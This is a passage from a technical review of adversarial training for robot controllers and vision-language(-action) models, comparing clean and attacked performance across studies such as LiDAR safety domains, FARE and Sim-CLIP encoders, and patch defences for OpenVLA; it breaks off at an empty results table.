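where c is larger when the spurious correlation is stronger. The attack subtracts the same ε from both terms, which takes a larger share of the smaller one. A spurious feature with the weaker signal therefore loses weight relative to the core feature, and one with the stronger signal gains. This is only a rough guide, because c also changes slightly with ε. It agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' finding that ℓ∞ training favours spurious features only when they have the larger scale.

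The improvement can be extremely small. When μ₁ = μ₂ = 1 and ζ = 0.75 in the equations, the spurious weight falls from 28.1% of the core weight before the attack to 27.9% after it, and accuracy on the balanced test rises by about 0.03 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with standard adversarial training, but only on artificial data and with linear classifiers. Their result shows that adversarial training doesn't always increase reliance on spurious features, but it gives little reason to expect a useful reduction in a robot.

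### Coarse patterns and single patches

A classifier can also shift its reliance among features of the object itself. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) investigated why adversarial training helps with noise and blur but harms recognition in fog or low contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.66% with ordinary training and 55.29% with adversarial training.

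The team separated images into fine patterns, which change over a few pixels, and coarse patterns, which change gradually across the picture. They then disturbed one pattern at a time. The adversarially trained network tolerated changes to fine patterns much better than the ordinary network did, but changes to the coarsest patterns misled it more easily. It had apparently stopped using fine detail and relied more on coarse patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb.

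Training on similar disturbances did not reliably fix this. When Yin and colleagues added random noise with the same mixture of coarse and fine patterns as fog to the training images, accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. A defence against camera noise might therefore make a robot perform worse in a dim or hazy room, and its developer would have to test for that.

ℓ∞ training can also concentrate reliance on very few pixels. According to *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023), networks trained this way fail more often than ordinary ones when random noise or an obstruction covers the pixels they use most. The linear theory suggests a reason, since an ℓ∞ limit penalises the sum of the weights and so pushes many of them to zero. In a robot's camera view, the gripper itself regularly covers part of the object.

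### What this predicts for robots

When training makes the object's appearance unreliable, a robot model can rely on other cues, probably including the background and the arm state (the measured position of the arm and gripper). This is a prediction, because none of these studies tested a VLA model before and after adversarial training.

Adversarial training should shift a model's reliance more to the arm state than to the background. An attack through the camera can disturb the background as well as the object, but it doesn't change the position readings. In Moayeri and colleagues' formula, only the weights on image features would then add to the penalty, so a model could reduce it by relying more on the arm state, whichever norm limited the attack. The shift should be largest where the demonstrations are so regular that the arm's position nearly determines the next movement.

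Many robot controllers already tend to rely on the arm's state over vision, even without any adversarial defence. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025), researchers removed the arm state from controllers that used wide-angle wrist cameras and relative movement commands. Average success on real robots rose from 0% to 85% when the height differed from training, and from 6% to 64% when the horizontal position differed. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple position signals suppressed visual learning.

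The prediction can apply only to models that use the arm state, and some do not. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), noise of 5 cm and 8 degrees in the reported hand position lowered the success rate of the model X-VLA by about 20 percentage points. The same noise did not change the outcome of any trial for another model, NORA.

The closest experiment with two sensors comes from driving. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained detectors to find cars, cyclists and pedestrians using a camera and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Adversarial training on whole camera images made the detectors much more vulnerable to attacks on the LiDAR, as one would expect if they had come to depend on it more. But the training also lowered one detector's score on unattacked inputs from 0.361 to 0.200, so it may have damaged the detector as a whole.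 The team measured robustness but did not remove either sensor to test how much the detectors relied on it. Training against attacks on both sensors reduced the side effects but added little robustness.

The nearest evidence from VLA models is a control in the PerturBot experiments, in which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with random noise and missing inputs. The model still lifted its gripper after closing it on nothing in 82% of trials, the same rate as with ordinary fine-tuning. Its score for responding correctly to visual changes rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. This training did little to change what the model relied on, but Liu and colleagues didn't search for the worst-case changes that, in the theory, give an undisturbed cue its advantage.

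## Driving and navigation robots trained against adversarial images

Researchers tried worst-case adversarial training on a real robot several years before VLA models became common. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) applied it to a wheeled robot that follows a person, and the robot worked best without it. A 2022 follow-up tested 456 more networks and reached nearly the same conclusion. Most of these networks were very small by current standards. But each relied on a single sensor and had no instruction or arm position as additional input, so a loss of perception is easier to see in their results than in results on LIBERO.

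### Training on safety domains

The robot has four wheels, a camera and a LiDAR scanner with 541 beams. Its operator switches it on and off with gestures, and while on, it should face the operator and stay about a metre away. One network, a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, sorts camera images into "enable", "disable" and "idle". A second network, with about 360,000 weights, turns each laser scan into one of seven choices: stay still, or go forwards or backwards, either straight, to the left or to the right.

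The team used standard adversarial training on the gesture network with 1,825 images, adjusting only its last few layers. The attack changed each colour value by at most ε, set to 1 or 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Changes this small are invisible to people.

The follow network needed a different kind of protection. Without a defence, an attacker could alter its laser scan so that it chose to drive forwards with a large object 10 cm ahead. The team wanted to rule this out for every scan that shows such an obstacle, including scans unlike any in the training data. They therefore replaced the small neighbourhood around each training example with a safety domain, a set of inputs that all require the same kind of answer:

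$$\min_\theta\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{\tilde x\in D_i}L\big(z_i,f_\theta(\tilde x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on n recorded examples. In the second, Dᵢ is a safety domain, zᵢ is the answer required everywhere in it, and λ sets the weight given to the k domains. If each Dᵢ is a small neighbourhood of one training example and zᵢ is that example's label, the second term is ordinary adversarial training.

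Here the domains contained scans with something within 20 cm of the robot's front, and the network had to choose anything except going forwards. The team computed an upper limit on the loss in each domain by running the whole range of readings through the network, layer by layer. This limit may be too high but never too low, so a network that passes is certain not to drive forwards for any scan in the domain.

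### Transient, systematic and conditional errors

Lechner and colleagues also wanted to know where a defended controller makes its mistakes. They call an answer wrong if its loss exceeds a threshold η, and define three patterns:

- A transient error is a wrong answer at one input when all the inputs close to it get right answers. For example, the robot misreads a single video frame of a "disable" gesture but reads the frames before and after correctly.
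- A systematic error is present at every input, as in a controller that always steers too far to the left.
- A conditional error affects one set of situations. The average loss is above η inside the set and below η outside it, as in a robot that drives well except in narrow hallways.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a controller's mistakes are scattered or concentrated in one kind of situation. Suppose two controllers are each right on 95% of their inputs. If the first one's mistakes are scattered at random, the robot usually recovers because the next reading is probably correct, and the chance of three wrong readings in a row is about 1 in 8,000. If the second one's mistakes are all on scans from narrow hallways, the next reading in a hallway is wrong too, and the robot never gets through.

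The defended SmolVLA's loss of colour choice fits the definition of a conditional error, because it mattered only where the task depended on colour.

Lechner and colleagues support their prediction of conditional errors with a theorem. After safety-domain training, the expected loss is no higher inside the domains than outside them:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\,\Big|\,x\in\bigcup_i D_i\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\,\Big|\,x\notin\bigcup_i D_i\Big]$$

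Training stops only when the worst loss in every domain is at most δ, so the average loss inside the domains is at most δ. The theorem assumes that the loss on the recorded examples is at least δ and that new data is no easier than the recorded data, so the average loss outside the domains is at least δ.

The assumptions therefore already contain most of the conclusion. The theorem also compares two kinds of input for one network, so it doesn't show that the defence made anything worse. To address that, the team argues that if distant examples don't influence each other and retraining alone causes no new errors, any new error must lie near the edge of a domain. The first condition is doubtful because the network processes all inputs with the same weights, but the prediction is specific enough to check on a robot.

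### Results on the robot

The team drove the robot through seven scenarios with each network, without any attacks. The LiDAR results were as follows.

| Safety level | Scans in which the robot must not go forwards | Validation accuracy (%) | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (standard training) | 84.7 | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | three neighbouring beams under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 76.8 | 5 of 7 |
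| 2 | one beam under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 73.4 | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | one beam under 20 cm, the rest up to 4 m | 53.2 | 0 of 7 |

At level 1, the robot failed to get around boxes and through a narrow hallway. At level 2, it failed there and at a gate. All these failures happened while it was moving forwards, and objects in such places are often just over 20 cm away. The errors were therefore conditional and close to the edge of the safety domains, as predicted. Tramèr and colleagues' digit classifiers likewise made new errors just beyond their training limit.

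The level 3 network had probably stopped choosing forward movement almost entirely, rather than breaking down completely. It scored 57.3% on its training data. The recorded scans were spread evenly over the seven choices, three of which go forwards, so a network that never went forwards could be right on at most four sevenths of them, or 57.1%. Never going forwards satisfies the safety requirement but is useless in a robot that has to follow someone.

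The gesture network gave a different pattern.

| Largest colour change in training (ε) | Accuracy on attacked training images (%) | Clean validation accuracy (%) | Misread gestures in seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7 (no attack) | 98.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 92.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 71.9 | 18 |

With ε = 1, clean accuracy fell by 5.6 points and the robot misread no more gestures than before. At safety level 1, the follow network lost not much more, 7.9 points, but the robot could no longer complete two of its seven scenarios. The two accuracies come from different tasks, but the contrast shows that the size of an average accuracy loss is a poor guide to its consequences.

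At ε = 2, the 18 misread gestures were spread over all seven scenarios, one to five in each, so Lechner and colleagues class them as transient. Their definition of transient also requires that nearly identical images be classified correctly, but they don't report checking this.

The gesture experiment is also a poor test of the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, because the network gained so little robustness. About 45% of the gesture images are "idle", so always answering "idle" would beat the 32.5% that the ε = 2 network scored under attack. Training only the last few layers may explain the small gain, since the earlier layers still produced features that an attacker could easily disturb.

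### The follow-up with 456 networks

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested whether newer techniques had eliminated the loss of accuracy from adversarial training. They tried larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's weights as well as the training images. They computed each attack in several small steps, with ε up to 8.

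In the driving task, networks with 440,000 to 7.7 million weights learned from a human driver to predict the curve of the road from a camera image. Each network then drove 400 times in a simulator built from real recordings, with 100 runs in each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. The training data covered only summer and winter. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

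Most of the undefended networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs. Heavy adversarial training harmed the larger network and the transformer less than the small one, but no network drove safely at the larger attack sizes. In autumn, adversarial training made every kind of network perform considerably worse. This could mean that the defended networks depended more on features that change with the season, but the team didn't test which features the networks used.

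The second task was also gesture recognition, but with all layers trained and 459 new test images. Each network was trained five times, and the table gives some of the average results, in per cent. Accuracy under attack was measured at ε = 8, regardless of the ε used in training, and on a different set of images from clean accuracy.

| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Clean test accuracy |
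|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | standard | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| ResNet50 | ε = 2 | 55.3 | 76.0 |
| ResNet152 | standard | 4.4 | 87.2 |
| ResNet152 | ε = 8 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| ViT-Small | standard | 0.8 | 94.1 |
| ViT-Large | standard | 20.8 | 85.9 |
| ViT-Large | ε = 8 | 58.0 | 47.2 |
| ViT-Large | ε = 8 with AWP | 89.7 | 88.9 |

The ResNet152 trained with ε = 8 very probably answered "idle" to nearly every image. The idle position appears in 41.4% of the test images and about 45% of the images from which the attacked set came, and the network's clean and robustness scores almost match these shares. Its clean score was also the same in all five training runs. Its apparent 40-point gain in robustness therefore seems to come from giving the same answer regardless of the image, a problem Jacobsen and colleagues had warned about.

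The last row is the strongest evidence against the 2021 verdict. With AWP, the largest transformer (304 million weights) was almost as accurate under attack as on clean images. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher than that of the same network with standard training, though the difference was within the variation between runs. It was still about five points below the best undefended network.

### What the "order of magnitude" compares

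Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of nominal accuracy, meaning accuracy without an attack, "still outweighs the improved robustness by an order of magnitude". In the gesture results, the ResNet50 trained with ε = 2 lost 17.5 points of nominal accuracy and gained 53 points under attack. This would contradict the conclusion if it compares points lost with points gained, as its wording suggests.

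The paper's argument is based on a different comparison, between the improvement that newer techniques bring to a defended network and the accuracy that the defence removes. The clearest figures come from the third task, in which the team repeated the safety-domain training with wider LiDAR networks. At level 2, the defence lowered the smallest network's accuracy from 83.2% to 76.3%, a loss of 6.9 points, and a network sixteen times as large recovered 2.2 points. At level 3, the loss was 31.4 points and the larger network recovered 2.1. The loss was about 3 times the recovery at level 2 and 15 times at level 3, so "an order of magnitude" is at best a rough summary. No defended network reached the 80% accuracy that the team, based on earlier trials with the robot, considered necessary for acceptable driving.

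Whether a defence is worth its cost also depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that all mistakes are equally bad and that a share p of the images are under attack. The ResNet50 trained with ε = 2 then makes fewer mistakes than the undefended one only if

$$76.0(1-p)+55.3\,p\;>\;93.5(1-p)+2.3\,p,$$

which requires p to be above about 25%. Few robots will be under attack that often. For the ViT-Large with AWP, compared with the undefended ViT-Small, the same calculation gives about 5.5%. A robot that could injure someone when attacked might justify the defence at a much lower rate. The verdict that adversarial training isn't ready thus rests partly on a judgement that attacks are rare, and the best network of 2022 had already weakened it considerably.

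### Later controllers

More recent work on simulated robots confirms that training against attacks can greatly reduce normal performance, but suggests that much of this loss is avoidable. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained four simulated walking and running robots by reinforcement learning. The controllers received measurements of the robot's state, not images, and an attacker could alter these measurements slightly. The table gives the average reward, first without an attack and then under the worst of six attacks.

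| Robot | Clean: standard | Clean: adversarial | Clean: BARPO | Attacked: standard | Attacked: adversarial | Attacked: BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 | 2101 | 3684 | 79 | 1001 | 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 | 2095 | 4732 | 336 | 1270 | 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 | 1412 | 4837 | −213 | 1079 | 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 | 1709 | 5024 | −3107 | 1648 | 2825 |

Ordinary adversarial training reduced the reward earned without an attack by between 32% and 72%. Li and colleagues' theory covers only adversarial changes that leave the best action the same, and it shows that a controller can then be both robust and optimal. They argue that training fails to find this controller because the strongest attacker makes many promising intermediate controllers look bad, so training ends with a cautious one that earns a low reward. In a small example with two states and two actions, training from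 about a third of the starting points ended at a poor solution of this kind.

The proposed fix, BARPO, trains against a weaker attacker, which tries to change the controller's choice of action as much as possible rather than minimize its reward. It also mixes in some standard training. On clean inputs, two of the robots did better with BARPO than with standard training alone, and the other two lost 4% and 7%. All four withstood attacks better than with ordinary adversarial training.

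This explanation can't cover SmolVLA's loss of colour choice, because rotating the hues changed the correct action. A better search wouldn't help with that. In reinforcement learning, the reward also shows when a cautious controller is failing at its task, whereas imitation learning has only the recorded movements.

The schedule of attacks seems to matter for physical disturbances too. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) disturbed the joint commands of simulated legged robots to imitate faulty motors. Raising the share of disturbed episodes at a fixed rate harmed normal performance, and adjusting that share to the controller's progress reduced the harm. In *Keep on Going*, a 2025 study of humanoid robots, the attacker intervened only at critical moments. Controllers trained this way succeeded 97.4%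 of the time in one test with randomly varied physical conditions, versus 77.3% for controllers trained without disturbances. Neither result concerns images, but both count against a general rule that adversarial training makes robots worse.

### From small networks to VLA models

Large driving models lie between the early robots and VLA models. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two pretrained models, UniAD and VAD, which turn camera images into a planned path. Their method adds worst-case noise to the images and to the signals between the model's parts. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's over the next three seconds.

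| Model | Training | Clean error | Error under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | none | 1.08 | 2.43 |
| UniAD | standard adversarial | 1.46 | 2.00 |
| UniAD | noise in every part | 1.28 | 1.72 |
| VAD | none | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| VAD | standard adversarial | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| VAD | noise in every part | 1.08 | 0.89 |

For UniAD, the new method raised the clean error by 20 cm and lowered the error under attack by 71 cm. For VAD, it raised the clean error by 35 cm and lowered the error under attack by 4 cm, and standard adversarial training made VAD worse even under attack. The VAD figures need some caution, because the model trained with noise in every part had a lower error under attack than without an attack. The attack was designed to raise the combined loss of all the model's tasks, so it may have barely changed the planned path. Still, pretraining clearly didn't let both models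 gain robustness with little loss of clean accuracy.

Reported losses are much smaller for VLA models. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, found that adversarially fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT's visual encoder lowered clean success on LIBERO's Goal suite only from 97.2% to 96.4%. Size and pretraining probably explain part of the difference, as the results for the largest transformer in 2022 suggest. They can't explain all of it, because the gesture networks that lost so much accuracy were pretrained too.

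The attacks and the tests also differ. That VLA defence targets patches, which cover only part of the image, while the gesture and driving attacks could change every pixel. A LIBERO success rate averages over tasks with many redundant cues, whereas the follower had to read its scans correctly to get through a gate. Over 500 trials, a loss of 0.8 points is four more failures. These could be unrelated errors, or they could be the only trials that required something the model can no longer detect.

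## Robust image encoders inside vision-language models

Researchers score vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about pictures, separately on skills such as captioning and reading text. These separate scores show more clearly than a single LIBERO score which ability a defence has damaged. VLA models also inherit their visual encoders from vision-language models. If a developer makes an encoder robust before robot training begins, the robot may inherit any loss of perception along with the robustness.

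Most of this work uses CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. One network, φ, turns a picture into features, and the other, ψ, does the same for text. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing the picture's features with those of sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest sentence. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, passes CLIP's image features to a language model through a small projection layer.

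CLIP has almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) changed each colour value in each image by at most 2/255, and CLIP's accuracy fell to practically zero on all 14 datasets they tried.

### TeCoA and FARE

Mao and colleagues devised the earliest recipe, TeCoA, which is adversarial training with CLIP as the classifier. It has three steps:

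- Turn the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into sentences and compute their text features once. The text encoder stays fixed.
- For each ImageNet photograph, search for the small change that makes the picture match its own class as badly as possible.
- Adjust the image encoder so that the altered picture matches its class again.

The loss for an altered picture z with the correct class y is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

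where t_k is the sentence for class k, and the cosine measures how closely two feature vectors point in the same direction. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies a similar loss to the text encoder.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this loss. It involves only ImageNet's classes, so training can distort features that matter for other tasks, such as reading a sign. It also ignores the length of the feature vector, even though LLaVA uses that length.

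Their alternative, FARE, needs neither labels nor text:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here φ_Org is the original, frozen CLIP encoder, and φ is the copy being trained. For each picture x, a ten-step search looks for the alteration z that moves φ's features furthest from φ_Org's features for the unaltered picture. Training then adjusts φ to reduce that distance. It makes two passes through ImageNet, which takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

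FARE protects the encoder's output on clean pictures. The unaltered picture is one of the allowed values of z, so a low loss also keeps the clean features close to the originals. A developer can then put the new encoder into a finished LLaVA without retraining the rest. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the match between a picture and any sentence t changes by a limited amount:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}$$

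If the features move by 5% of their length, the cosine changes by at most 0.1. Labels with clearly different scores keep their order, but labels with nearly equal scores can swap, so the guarantee is weakest for fine distinctions.

FARE probably discards weak features, as adversarial training did in Tsipras and colleagues' linear classifiers. Suppose one component of the original features is +*m* when a detail is present and −*m* when it is absent, and an attack can shift it by up to *a*. If training can only multiply this component by a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the worst-case error is (1 − *w*)*m* + *wa*. This error is smallest at *w* = 1 if *m* is larger than *a* and at *w* = 0 if *m* is smaller, so FARE would drop a weak component even though its target includes it. Small lettering probably produces a weak component. A real encoder can also learn to reduce *a*, so this calculation is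 only a guide.

With ε = 0, the FARE loss is zero from the start, so training changes nothing. Any ability lost under FARE must therefore result from training against attacks.

### Sim-CLIP and adversarial pretraining

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, train an encoder to give a clean picture and an attacked copy feature vectors that point the same way. An encoder could achieve this by giving every picture identical features, much like the useless classifier that Jacobsen and colleagues described. To prevent this, the method holds the clean features constant while it adjusts the attacked ones, then swaps the roles and averages the two losses. Unlike FARE's loss, this loss doesn't use the original encoder, so the features stay near CLIP's only because training starts from CLIP and is short.

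Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained an encoder called ΔCLIP against attacks from the start, using DataComp-1B, a set of about a billion captioned pictures from the web. The attack alters a picture so that the encoder matches it to the wrong captions, and training restores the right match. Training had three stages, with picture width increasing from 112 to 336 pixels, and the encoder processed about 5.8 billion examples in all. Web captions describe far more than 1,000 classes of object, so this training puts more pressure on an encoder to keep varied features.

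### Clean and attacked scores by task

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built a separate LLaVA around each of several encoders. They trained the projection layer and the language model anew for each encoder so that both could adapt to it. Two of the encoders, AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXL-H, come from a family that was adversarially pretrained on web images. AdvXL-H was also adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet.

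Each cell below gives the clean score followed by the score under the strongest attack, which could change colour values by up to 8/255. The caption scores measure similarity to human-written captions and can exceed 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Encoder | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | OKVQA | VQAv2 | VizWiz | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 121.3 / 1.6 | 79.4 / 0.5 | 56.3 / 0 | 75.5 / 0 | 43.6 / 0 | 42.9 / 0 |
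| FARE | 108.7 / 17.9 | 66.4 / 8.2 | 52.4 / 8.1 | 67.1 / 19.1 | 43.7 / 23.9 | 31.0 / 5.7 |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 / 15.0 | 64.5 / 7.4 | 53.0 / 12.8 | 65.1 / 21.8 | 42.5 / 13.2 | 24.9 / 4.7 |
| AdvXL-H | 106.3 / 43.9 | 59.5 / 22.0 | 51.2 / 23.0 | 65.8 / 30.3 | 40.4 / 23.7 | 21.0 / 8.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 / 53.1 | 71.9 / 30.0 | 53.8 / 26.6 | 72.4 / 37.6 | 42.3 / 23.0 | 39.0 / 16.4 |

The questions in TextVQA are about writing in the picture, and clean scores fell far more on it than on the other benchmarks with three of the four robust encoders. With FARE, the score fell by 28% on TextVQA, compared with 10% on COCO captions, 11% on the general questions of VQAv2 and 7% on OKVQA, which also requires outside knowledge. The TextVQA score fell by 42% with Sim-CLIP and 51% with AdvXL-H. Each score comes from 500 pictures, so differences of this size are not due to chance.

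Scores on VizWiz barely changed. Its questions are about photographs taken by blind people, and many of the photographs don't show the answer, so a model can do fairly well without much visual detail.

Hossain and Imteaj reported that LLaVA did at least as well on clean pictures with their more robust encoder as with CLIP. But they used the two captioning tests, along with VizWiz and OKVQA, and none of these focuses on reading text.

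The loss seems to be in the encoder itself. When Schlarmann and colleagues put FARE into an already trained LLaVA, its TextVQA score fell from 37.1% to 27.6%, a relative loss of 26%. Malik and colleagues retrained the rest of the model around FARE, and the relative loss was no smaller. They also gave LLaVA the features of both CLIP and AdvXL-G, a larger relative of AdvXL-H. TextVQA accuracy rose from 24.3% with AdvXL-G alone to 46.2% with both, so the language model could read text when it had the right features. The defended SmolVLA has a different fault, because its frozen encoder still supplied colour information.

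There is less evidence on counting and small objects. VQAv2 includes counting questions, and the MME perception test covers counting, position and colour, but the published comparisons give only overall scores. Wang and colleagues report MME totals of 1,511 for CLIP, 1,293 for FARE and 1,187 for TeCoA. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture, Malik and colleagues found that wrong answers rose from 12.9% with CLIP to 19.8% with FARE and 21.7% with Sim-CLIP, but they don't separate the results by object size. None of these tests measures how precisely a model locates an object, which matters every time a robot grasps something.

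### What an average over tasks hides

FARE lowered the average score on the four question-answering tests from 54.6% to 48.5%, a relative drop of 11%. The score fell by more than a quarter on TextVQA but did not fall on VizWiz.

Schlarmann and colleagues' classification results are more extreme. On 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning, FARE averaged 61.1% accuracy, compared with CLIP's 73.1%. On CalTech, a set of everyday objects, accuracy rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.7%. On EuroSAT, where the model sorts satellite pictures into ten kinds of land use, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. If only EuroSAT had been affected, the average would have dropped by 3.4 points. Likewise, a robot that could no longer do one of LIBERO's 40 standard tasks would lose at most 2.5 points from its average success rate.

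An average can also include tests on which the original model already does too poorly to show a loss. On PCAM, where the model decides whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, CLIP scored 52.0% and FARE scored 50.0%. CLIP was already close to guessing, as the undefended π0.5 was when it chose between the red and blue balls.

Training with weaker attacks reduces some performance losses more than others. When Schlarmann and colleagues halved the attack limit from 4/255 to 2/255, FARE's TextVQA score in LLaVA rose from 27.6% to 31.9%, but its EuroSAT score recovered only to 25.4%.

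### More data and larger models

Large-scale pretraining greatly improves the trade-off. LLaVA scored 45.1% on TextVQA with ΔCLIP, compared with 46.1% with CLIP at the same image size. AdvXLCLIP-L, which has the same architecture as CLIP, kept 91% of CLIP's reading score, so robustness doesn't require the damage seen in FARE and Sim-CLIP. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, scored within a point of CLIP on TextVQA and much higher than CLIP under attack.

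The training data seem to matter more than size. AdvXL-H had the same kind of pretraining as AdvXLCLIP-H, followed by adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. It scored 21.0% on TextVQA, compared with 42.3% for AdvXLCLIP-H, but on COCO captions the difference was only 13%. The larger AdvXL-G scored only 22.6% on TextVQA. Some of this loss may come from ImageNet's narrow set of labels rather than from the attacks. Malik and colleagues could not separate the two causes because they had no encoder with ordinary ImageNet fine-tuning for comparison.

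Training that rewards reading can preserve a model's ability to read text. *ArmorOCR* (2026) trained a model to read text disguised or blended into a picture, and the model's scores on three ordinary reading benchmarks stayed about the same.

More data did not restore every ability, however. ΔCLIP scored 37.8% on EuroSAT, well below CLIP's 61.4%. The comparisons with CLIP also favor the robust encoders, because ΔCLIP is larger than CLIP and learned from different data. An undefended encoder with ΔCLIP's size and data might outperform CLIP, in which case these comparisons understate the performance lost to adversarial training.

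### From vision-language models to robots

No published study seems to have put a TeCoA, FARE, Sim-CLIP or adversarially pretrained encoder into a VLA model and measured task success. VLA models do need to be more robust. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) reports that OpenVLA completed 19 of 24 LIBERO trials on clean images, but only 4 when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255.

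The closest experiments start from models that already control robots. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the visual encoder to give similar features for clean and attacked images. Zhang and colleagues took the weight changes from such training in the encoders of two OpenVLA-OFT models and added them to the encoder of a third model, trained on the Goal suite. The third model's success rate on clean images stayed at 97.2% with a rescaled average of the two changes and fell to 93.0% with the change from the Spatial suite alone. Neither experiment shows how a robot would perform with an encoder made robust before robot training.

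The likely effect depends on whether robot training changes the encoder. If the encoder stays frozen, as in SmolVLA, robot training can't recover details that the encoder's features no longer contain. A robot with a frozen FARE encoder might therefore sort large objects as well as before but confuse two bottles that differ only in their labels.

If the developer also trains the encoder, as OpenVLA's did, robot data might restore some detail but also reduce the encoder's robustness. Malik and colleagues saw signs of this loss of robustness when they continued adversarial training in LLaVA. Under the strongest attack, the average caption score was 43.5 when AdvXLCLIP-L was frozen and 35.1 when it was also trained. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) found that VLA models designed to keep their pretrained features did better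 on average across four manipulation tasks than their ordinary counterparts.

The order of training may also matter. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA adversarially with an undefended CLIP encoder, its average clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it still scored zero under the strongest attack. The same training with AdvXLCLIP-L as the starting encoder lowered the clean score only from 96.1 to 92.1 and slightly improved robustness. If VLA models behave similarly, adversarial training that starts from an undefended encoder could reduce clean performance much more than necessary.

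Adding an ordinary encoder to restore lost detail would probably make the model vulnerable to attack again. When LLaVA used CLIP alongside AdvXL-G, it could read text again, but its COCO caption score under a moderate attack fell from 93.2 to 18.1. OpenVLA already combines two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, so making only one of them robust might not protect the robot much.

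## Patch and sensor defences judged by benchmark success

Nobody seems to have tested a ready-made robust encoder in a robot, but several teams have trained VLA models directly to withstand patches, sensor interference and other disturbances. Most report little loss of performance on clean inputs, based mainly on success rates on the LIBERO benchmark. However, the SmolVLA model that Watanabe and colleagues left unable to choose by colour also scored well on LIBERO. A small drop in clean LIBERO performance therefore needs further examination before it can count as evidence that a defended model still perceives what it needs.

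### Matching the features of unpatched images

Xu and colleagues defend OpenVLA by retraining only its visual encoder. They paste a patch of 50 by 50 pixels into each training image, which covers about 5% of the picture. A search that runs alongside the training keeps changing the patch to push the encoder's features away from those of the unpatched image. Every 1,000 steps the search starts again from random noise, so the encoder meets many different patches. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ is trained to minimise

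$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\alpha\,\big\|\mathcal{E}(v)-\mathcal{E}_{\text{orig}}(v)\big\|_2^2+(1-\alpha)\,\big\|\mathcal{E}(v\oplus\delta)-\mathcal{E}_{\text{orig}}(v)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here v is a camera image, v ⊕ δ is the same image with the patch δ pasted over part of it, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{orig}}$ is the frozen original encoder. The first term keeps the new encoder's features for clean images close to the original encoder's. The second trains it to give a patched image the features of the clean one, much as FARE does for small changes to every pixel. The team set α to 0.5, so both terms count equally. Because the features stay close to the originals, the new encoder can replace the old one in OpenVLA without further training of the other parts.

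The table gives failure rates in per cent, with and without a patch optimised by the team's own attack.

| Suite | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Patched, undefended | Patched, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
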